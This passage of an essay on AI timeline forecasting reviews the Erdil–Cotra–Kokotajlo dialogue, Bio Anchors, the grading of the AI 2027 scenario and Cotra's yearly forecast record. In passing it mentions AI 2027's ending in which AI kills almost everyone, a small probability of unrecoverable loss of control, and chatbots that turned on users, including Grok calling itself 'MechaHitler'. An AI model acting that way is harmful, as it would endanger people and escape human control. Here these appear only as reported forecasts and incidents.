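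Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think a model like theirs had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. But if the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to such an AI, so his dates stretched very far into the future. The conversation shows that most of Cotra's disagreement with Erdil was about how far to trust a model they both understood, although the three medians alone suggest that she was closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil.

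None of the three medians has come due. Kokotajlo's will at the end of 2027.

### What they expected to see first

Erdil also described how he expected the next ten years to go. He thought AI might win gold at the Olympiad in five years, but it did so in 20 months. He also thought that in ten years a single AI company might have revenue of about $30 billion a year. In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a review under the dialogue that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. On that trend OpenAI would reach $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue.

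Erdil accepted this and moved his median from 40 years away to 30. Mathematics and revenue had moved two or three times as fast as he expected, but he didn't cut the median by a half or two-thirds because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved about on trend. He had already named loss of coherence over long chains of thought in 2023 as a reason why AI would not replace engineers. Without the conversation, nobody could have told whether he had picked that reason afterwards.

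Cotra found that AI had progressed faster than she expected in one way and slower in another. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started funding new tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to master them in two to three years, but by early 2025 it looked as if that would take only one to one and a half. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but none existed. Her timelines became substantially shorter, and she wrote that they would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if such an assistant had arrived too.

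Other readers questioned the part of her evidence that suggested faster progress. One pointed out that on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the models in a recent government evaluation had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary expert might need hours. They couldn't agree on how long the tasks were, even though they had a written expectation to compare against.

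Cotra's views have kept changing, and her yearly forecasts record the changes more fully. Asterisk reports in its introduction to a later debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, that she thinks AI able to sustain itself without any people is "nearly imminent". That is a different milestone from remote jobs, and the phrase has the same problem as "a serious possibility".

Kokotajlo replied to Cotra that the missing assistant did not count against him. In August 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI in which "the age of the AI assistant" began only at the start of 2026. He expected useful assistants a year or two before superintelligence, because he thought a company with a popular assistant could soon build a version that greatly sped up the company's research.

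The date was about right for programmers but probably early for everyone else. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Kokotajlo suggested under the old dialogue in 2026 that millions of people now treated AI as a coworker. One reader agreed about coders but still used AI mostly as a chatbot for their own job and errands. Kokotajlo has also said that the 2021 story was an easier task than his later work, because it mostly extended ordinary trends and stopped before AI began to transform its own development.

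### Six stages

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a fast route to superintelligence in six stages. He asked the others what probability they would give to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) by 2027 if each stage came true.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
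| 1. Early 2024: a bigger model that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a still bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker; researchers at AI labs are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
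| 6. Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The changes in the forecasters' odds are a better guide than their medians to where they disagreed. Going from the start to stage 4 multiplies Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7, so they roughly agreed on how strong that evidence would be and differed mainly in their starting odds. Stage 5 then only doubles Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds, but multiplies Erdil's by more than 40.

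When the others asked about this, they learned that Erdil had read stage 5 as an AI that could do nearly all the work of running a lab. He said that if it could automate the research but not the lab's other work, he might barely change his estimate. They found this crux only because his number looked odd.

Erdil also warned that the stages were too vague to check later. In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late, except that AI still did not truly learn on the job. A reader pointed out that the three of them should then put the chance of superintelligence in the next few years at 90%, 75% and 30%, and that all three seemed to be lower. Erdil answered that he no longer remembered how he had interpreted stage 4, but that he must have had something more impressive in mind, since he did not think the chance was 30%. He put progress at around the 75th to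 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and thought a jump from 6% to 30% would have needed the 90th or higher. Kokotajlo then conceded that it was arguable whether even stage 3 had been reached.

Erdil may well be right about what he meant. But he inferred the meaning of his old promise from his present belief, and a forecaster who didn't want to change his mind could do the same. The table gave precise probabilities for vaguely defined events, so it didn't commit anyone to much. Greenblatt had a similar problem a year earlier, when he called the scenario somewhat too aggressive for 2024 and Kokotajlo explained that it had been a thought experiment. Kokotajlo's actual median was about a year later.

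Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years he would probably be able to run most of them with AI in place of engineers, and Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15. They planned to move towards each other's position depending on what happened in the first four years. Kokotajlo would be judging his own prediction, but he would at least know whether the experiments had run.

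He has since repeated the staged exercise with other groups. They told him having to write out their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so he mostly dropped the discussion from later versions. Greenblatt, who knew of these sessions, wasn't sure how much anyone had changed their mind.

### Right in its parts, wrong in its date

The model that Kokotajlo and Cotra shared developed from a report Cotra drafted in 2020, known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI by comparing it with biological systems such as the human brain. She then estimated that companies would have that much computation around the 2050s.

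Scott Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of the hard parts had held up. AI improved mainly through more computation, companies built enormous data centres, and the brain comparison still looks reasonable. But he thinks the 2050s are no longer plausible, mostly because of one number.

That number is the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra's model multiplies raw computation by how efficiently algorithms use it, and she expected the product to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold from raw computation and 3.0-fold from algorithms. Cotra had allowed for algorithms improving only 1.3-fold. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve factors of ten, so a rough version of the sum is

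years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

This gives about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch AI's. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. The full model has more terms and gave later dates than this calculation does, but the corrections affect it similarly. When John Crox put the new figures into a 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

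Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this term than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months (about a 1.7-fold improvement a year). She assumed slower progress because a transformative AI would be a harder target. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist questioned that part of the forecast at the time. Because she had shown her working, people could later replace one number and keep the rest. If she had published just the forecast of "the 2050s", they would have learned only that she seemed to be wrong.

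Even that verdict is provisional, because nobody has built a human-level AI by the report's standards. Alexander is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, one of which he helped write. If progress stalled for a decade, Cotra's date would start to look sensible again.

Beliefs that people never wrote down are much harder to revisit. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra listed people whose views in 2020 had proved more accurate than her own. She noted that Kokotajlo had been "clearly on record". She also named Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but gave no date or probability for him. Any dispute about what Open Philanthropy's staff believed about AI in 2020 is therefore hard to settle. One side can cite the 2050s forecast, which comes from a single employee's draft, and the other can cite Cotra's recollection that one of the founders had a more accurate view. She may be remembering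 correctly, but she was writing three years later, after ChatGPT, and Fischhoff's experiments give good reason to want a record from the time.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The most thorough attempt to grade an AI scenario concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published in April 2025, it is a detailed story with many numbers, in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

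Grading a scenario first requires knowing what kind of forecast it was. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They couldn't just choose the most likely event at each step. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always picks the likelier option will never include it. The dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same day as the scenario, Alexander told readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

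The authors expected events to happen later than in the scenario. From April 2025, the middle of 2027 was 27 months away and the middle of 2028 was 39. If Kokotajlo's median was right, events should have moved at about 70% (27/39) of the scenario's speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, shows the idea. The best score was 72% at the start, the scenario had it at 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. The simplest way to get a multiplier is to divide the progress made by the progress predicted:

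(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

For some quantities it is more natural to compare times. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI got there in October, after six, which gives a multiplier of about 0.33. Its revenue did better, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. (That also put it two-thirds of the way to Erdil's ten-year figure after only two years.)

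Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%. Their main ways of averaging gave 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they did not want those to dominate. They defended this choice on its merits rather than by citing a rule written in 2025, but it did give them the lower grade.

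They then used the pace to estimate dates. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Where the grades are soft

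One of the grades depends on which version of the forecast counts. The evaluation group METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical trajectory from the forecasters' own 2025 model. But the graph they had shared with readers contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. They reported both figures.

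The item on research uplift measures how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The authors had started the scenario with an estimate for early 2025 that they later decided was too high. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning. The old baseline would therefore have shown no progress in nine months, while the new one showed progress from a lower starting point. In a later update, they acknowledged that starting lower is a real way of being behind schedule and that "pace" is an awkward word for it.

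Nobody knows well how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the evidence is about coding, which is only part of that research. Doubling the speed of coding would speed up the research as a whole by much less, because computing power also limits progress. METR ran a randomised trial with early-2025 tools and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average of 4x. So grading a prediction of how much AI speeds up research mostly means comparing one guess with another.

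The AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. The team put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for its own forecasts. However, it had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where reality had been far behind. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but the rise from 65% to 75% partly reflects this change in what the team counted, so it doesn't show that the original scenario was more accurate than first graded.

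Their biggest miss was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no change, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but they still counted the miss. They also marked down their section on mid-2026, in which China's government pools its AI companies' efforts, because there was no sign that this had happened.

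The verbal predictions leave more room for interpretation. The authors judged most of them to be on pace, but admitted that one, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. Another prediction was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had turned on their users unprompted. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and since Grok's was partly provoked, the authors left the case open. Readers questioned other passages, including one that put a single company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors replied that the real lead was zero to two months. One reader asked which company they thought was leading, since different companies were ahead at different things.

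Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more basic objection by comparing the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. *AI 2027* implies that, at 80% reliability, AI should by now be able to do tasks more than 110 times as long as those it manages at either company. This doesn't make the time-horizon grade wrong, because the authors forecast METR's measure and checked their forecast against it. But a forecast can be on pace on a test and still be far from how AI performs at work, the same gap Barnett saw after losing his bet.

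### Changing their minds in both directions

The authors have also kept publishing new forecasts. Kokotajlo's have moved a lot, but the rows below are not strictly comparable because the milestones vary.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
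| January 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project team moved their forecasts later during 2025. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than their *AI 2027* model had. They had become less confident that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the coding. By April 2026 they were moving their forecasts earlier again, because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and the newest AI models impressed them.

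In August, Lifland looked back at his 2025 decision to overrule the team's old model. The model had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he had said 2030 to allow for things it might have missed. He was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him. Kokotajlo had become somewhat more confident because three different methods gave him nearly the same date.

Three months later they reversed course. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a speedup that had arrived five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's forecast of 2030 for a less capable system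 had looked good for one summer, but he had learned that by comparing an old forecast with his current one, which had now changed.

It helped that they had published the August numbers. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, their most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7-fold or more by November, which is a loss of at least 4.6 bits on the log score. They reported this themselves and looked for what was wrong with the model. That loss depends on the speedup having reached 1.7-fold, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and there would be much less to explain if it was near 1.3.

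Other people who follow AI closely thought they had moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He suspects many people who changed their minds in November were catching up on updates they should have made months earlier, when the AI companies were already describing the same acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings on how far AI can automate AI research, but then grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. He argues that whether an AI that automates AI research could soon do everything else is a separate question, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Someone who doubted before METR's report that the first ability would soon lead to the second has no reason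 to stop doubting it now. Erdil made the same distinction in 2023, when he explained what would and would not change his mind at stage 5.

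## What can a yearly record of AI forecasts teach the person who keeps it?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded a one-off story they had written. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts in Bio Anchors and the 2023 dialogue came up earlier, has since started a yearly record. In January 2026 she scored the numerical forecasts she had written down about a year earlier and published new ones, which she revisited twice before the end of the summer.

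### Too high on benchmarks, too low on revenue

On 13 December 2024, Cotra answered a public survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part. Five questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework, one about AI companies' revenue and one about how much the public cares about AI.

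Cotra published her results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on that benchmark jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. She did fine on the risk levels and expected the public to care somewhat more than it did. Her worst miss was revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together earn at a rate of $17 billion a year by December 2025, but the survey team put the true figure at $30.5 billion.

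This surprised her because she felt she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, expecting too little of benchmarks and too much of real-world use. She couldn't check, since she hadn't registered clear predictions then.

She also had trouble working out how she had gone wrong on revenue. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. Then she decided that she must have taken the starting figure in the survey, $4.5 billion, and multiplied it by a growth rate. A friend who looked into it thought the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. If so, her miss splits into two parts:

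30.5 / 17 = (6.4 / 4.5) × (4.77 / 3.78) ≈ 1.42 × 1.26

The first factor is the error in the starting figure. The second is actual growth from the corrected start (4.77-fold) divided by the growth she assumed (3.78-fold). On a log scale, the starting figure accounts for about 60% of the miss. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the typical respondent also underestimated revenue. The starting figure may help explain this, since everyone who took the survey saw it.

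The date of an answer also matters. Kokotajlo came 41st of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, but eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. Cotra also answered before o3, so it would be unfair to compare her with people who answered in January.

### Ranges for 2026

Cotra's new forecasts included five quantities. For four of them she gave a 20th and an 80th percentile as well as a median.

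| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Latest figure in January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest METR time horizon at 50% reliability | 4 h 49 min | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks | 154 | None given | 169 | None given |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
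| People naming technology as the top issue in Gallup's poll | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

The outcome should fall between a forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles about 60% of the time. Someone whose ranges always contain the answer is also badly calibrated, because the ranges are too wide.

Because Cotra gave her reasoning, readers can also spot a mistake in it. She describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase from $30.5 billion, but it is 3.6 times as much, and five times would be about $150 billion. Anyone who scores her in January will presumably use the $110 billion she wrote, even though her argument supports a higher number.

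She also gave small probabilities to four extreme events happening by the end of 2026. The most likely, at 10%, was that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave 5% to AI that beats the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. If none of them happens, someone who gave all four no chance will score only 0.27 bits better than her in total. One year without the first event can't show whether 10% was reasonable, and the other three depend largely on the first, so their absence adds little evidence.

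### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

By 5 March, Cotra thought her time-horizon forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by December, and that she raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On that estimate, more than half of the doublings she expected for the year had already happened.

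The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have barely moved or already passed Cotra's 80th percentile for December. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

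Her original range had left little room for that. Reaching 40 hours takes about three doublings from the January level, and reaching 100 takes more than four. If her forecast had the usual bell shape on a log scale, she gave only about a 1% chance to anything above 100 hours. Her median was sensible given the trend, but she was too sure the trend would hold.

It may never be possible to score this forecast properly. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough long tasks to measure such horizons, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes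 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend that Cotra extended includes that easy range, so it mixes easy doublings with hard ones.

### Ten tasks

In January Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. She went through all ten on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026).

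| Area | Task at about 80% | In August | Task at about 20% | In August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Not yet, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
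| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt | Probably done | Make a game as good as ones she named | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |

The Olympiad was the easiest to judge, since several systems got a perfect 42 in July. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, the best agent Cotra found won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up, even with software built for the game. Her August post compares the AI with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice. The January version on the EA Forum doesn't mention 50 hours, but the AI fell short of both standards.

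Cotra had forecast what AI would be able to do, but for some tasks she could only look at what people had done with it. She judged that AI could not yet plan a wedding, because she would have heard about the first one. She was more lenient about the visual novel. Some makers of games on sale claimed that AI had done almost all the work. She suspected they had done much more than write one paragraph, but she thought a good agent could probably meet her terms.

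The forecast about the mathematics paper was harder to judge. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first thought this settled the question. Then several people told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. On Planned Obsolescence she calls the result ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Like Erdil with his stage 4, she was deciding afterwards what she had meant, although her interpretation counts against her own forecast.

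In January Cotra planned to ask friends who understand AI well about anything that was hard to test, but by August she was delegating much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer about the party was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the item as unclear. Fable's first answer about the four-minute video was that AI had managed it, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they gave simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

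Asking for examples is a good check, but it only covers what the models find, and several models can agree because they have all missed the same thing. For *AI predictions 2025 report card*, another yearly self-review, dantaylorwatt had several models grade each prediction and was surprised that they all left out several relevant product launches.

### From 0.10 to 0.28

How well Cotra did depends on the three doubtful items (the party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper). A forecast counts as right here if an 80% task was done or a 20% task wasn't. Each right forecast adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the sum of squared gaps, and each wrong one adds 0.8², or 0.64. With r right out of ten:

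Brier score = (0.04r + 0.64(10 − r)) / 10

| Reading | Party | Visual novel | Mathematics paper | Right out of ten | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: nothing doubtful counts as done | No | No | No | 7 | 0.22 |
| Generous: everything doubtful counts as done | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 0.16 |
| Best for Cotra | Yes | Yes | No | 9 | 0.10 |
| Worst for Cotra | No | No | Yes | 6 | 0.28 |

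Under the generous reading, Cotra gets exactly the score that a perfectly calibrated person should expect from forecasts of 80% and 20%. Four of the five likelier tasks count as done, as does one of the five others, which matches her forecasts. Counting the mathematics paper as done is generous to AI, but it worsens her score by 0.06. At worst, she does slightly worse than someone who gives every task a 50% chance and scores 0.25.

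All four scores are provisional because tasks can still move from "not done" to "done" until the deadline on 31 December. If the four-minute video arrives in time and nothing else changes, the strict score improves to 0.16 and the generous one to 0.10.

Cotra felt that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track, but she shows no calculation for this. Her ten probabilities add up to five expected completions by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecast and the deadline had passed, so a steady pace would have meant three. Five were done on a generous reading, which is two-thirds faster than expected, and two on a strict reading, which is a third slower. A steady pace is a crude assumption, partly because the Olympiad happens only in July, but whether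 AI was ahead of her forecast or behind it clearly depends on how the doubtful items are counted.

She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme events. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. People she respects had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

Cotra doesn't appear to have rescored the ten tasks since August. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led her to make a much larger update, which she explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She reasoned that since progress had doubled in speed without computing power growing any faster, better algorithms had to be arriving two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, the work must have sped up by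 the square of that, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and called the figure very uncertain. This estimate makes her 10% forecast look less far-fetched, but a company may still need its researchers even if they work ten times faster.

### How little ten forecasts prove

Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight of ten predictions right. Someone who is right only 60% of the time still has about a 17% chance, so a score that high doesn't rule out the weaker forecaster.

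The same comparison applies to Cotra's results. Each right forecast multiplies the odds that she is the kind of forecaster who is right 80% of the time, rather than 60%, by 0.8/0.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.4. With eight of ten right, the odds rise by a factor of 2.5, which is modest support. With seven right, they fall very slightly. Her record is therefore either weak evidence of skill or no evidence of it, depending on one disputed verdict. Telling the two kinds of forecaster apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 55 independent forecasts, or more than five years at ten a year.

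The ten outcomes are also correlated, since a year of fast progress helps AI with all ten tasks. With the average correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the ten tasks give about as much evidence on whether Cotra expects too much or too little of AI as 2.7 independent tasks would. Adding tasks hardly helps, because fifty would give as much evidence as 3.2 independent ones and no number would give more than 3.3, so she needs forecasts from more years.

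Counting right answers can even hide the error she most wants to find, which is misjudging the pace of AI progress. In a fast year, AI does more of the tasks she put at 80%, which raises her count, and more of the ones she put at 20%, which lowers it. These effects partly cancel out, so it is more useful to compare the number of tasks AI did with the five she expected.

Other people's errors also help show what kind of year it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts, the general public and he himself had all expected slower progress than the previous 18 months brought. A forecaster who did well over that period may only have a habit of expecting fast progress.

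### Who picked the questions, and who graded them?

Cotra wrote the ten tasks herself and had the final say on the grades. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the report grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018.

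The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count in full. The 2025 predictions had two hits and five partial hits, so their rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partial hits are counted.

The State of AI Report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can tell whether its authors are well calibrated. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events. That is reasonable, but a 48% hit rate would be superb for events with a 20% chance and poor for events with a 70% chance. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) provides an outside estimate for one year. Its 31 forecasters expected the authors to judge about four of eight predictions true, and the authors judged five true. Outsiders can misjudge the difficulty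 too. DeepLearning.AI's *The Year AI Went Industrial* said the 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", and gave as an example that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. The report later graded that prediction a miss.

Some of the grades are generous. One prediction for 2022 was that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the model that earned the hit scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it failed both conditions. Another prediction, that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over the 2024 US election, was graded a partial hit with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time". *AI predictions for 2027* also says that predictions are never edited after publication, but according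 to a note beside one from 2023, the next year's report broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds".

Readers can find these cases only because the authors publish a reason for every grade. The authors are also strict about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. They count this as a miss because it happened a few years late, rather than using the excuse that "it happened eventually," which Tetlock and colleagues describe.

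Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* reviews 12 predictions about 2025 that she picked from public posts, all but one by other people. She judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Most of the errors were overestimates, the opposite of what Todd found. The two reviews cover different people, questions and months, and Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Only one of the 12 predictions included a probability. Taylor also had to interpret some of them. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI would soon write 90% of code, and she marked this false because she didn't consider lines of code a relevant measure.

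| Record | Who picked the questions | Who graded them | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2025 | The survey's organisers | The survey's organisers | Numerical forecasts |
| Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 | Cotra | Cotra, with two AI models | 80% or 20% |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | None |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | Taylor, from public posts | Mostly Taylor | One of 12 |

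The survey is the best arrangement of the four. Lifland, who was in charge of resolving its questions and chose how to score them, kept his own name off the leaderboard. But its questions were mostly about things that are easy to count, while Cotra's predictions about a party and a wedding are closer to what people want from AI.

### Keeping a record

Someone who wants to keep a record of their own could do it like this:

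1. Take some questions from a public survey, so that other people's answers are available for comparison, and write the rest about things that matter to you. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a member of staff picked three tasks from work, including writing an article and moving one from Google Docs to the company's website. The test was whether the result would be good enough to use. The writer put the chances at 5% to 10% by the end of 2026 and named a date by which each would reach 50%. Repeat some questions every year.

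2. Give each event a probability, and each quantity a median with a 20th and an 80th percentile. Before settling on the 80th percentile, work out what rate of growth it implies. Cotra's allowed for about three doublings in a year.

3. Write down the starting figure, where it came from, the growth rate and the main reason for expecting it. Add a rival forecast, such as a simple extension of the trend. An AI forecast would also do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions.

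4. Name a judge who has no stake in the answer, and say whether a task counts when AI could do it or only when someone has shown it doing so. If AI models help with the grading, use more than one and ask each for its best single example. Say which version of a figure counts, because published scores change. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the year-end result for one benchmark rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.

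5. Fix a review date and review everything on it. Cotra went back to her tasks in August after a run of news about AI and mathematics. People who review only when something surprises them will mostly review after fast progress. If you change your mind before the date, add the new forecast next to the old one and score both.

6. Sort the errors by cause:

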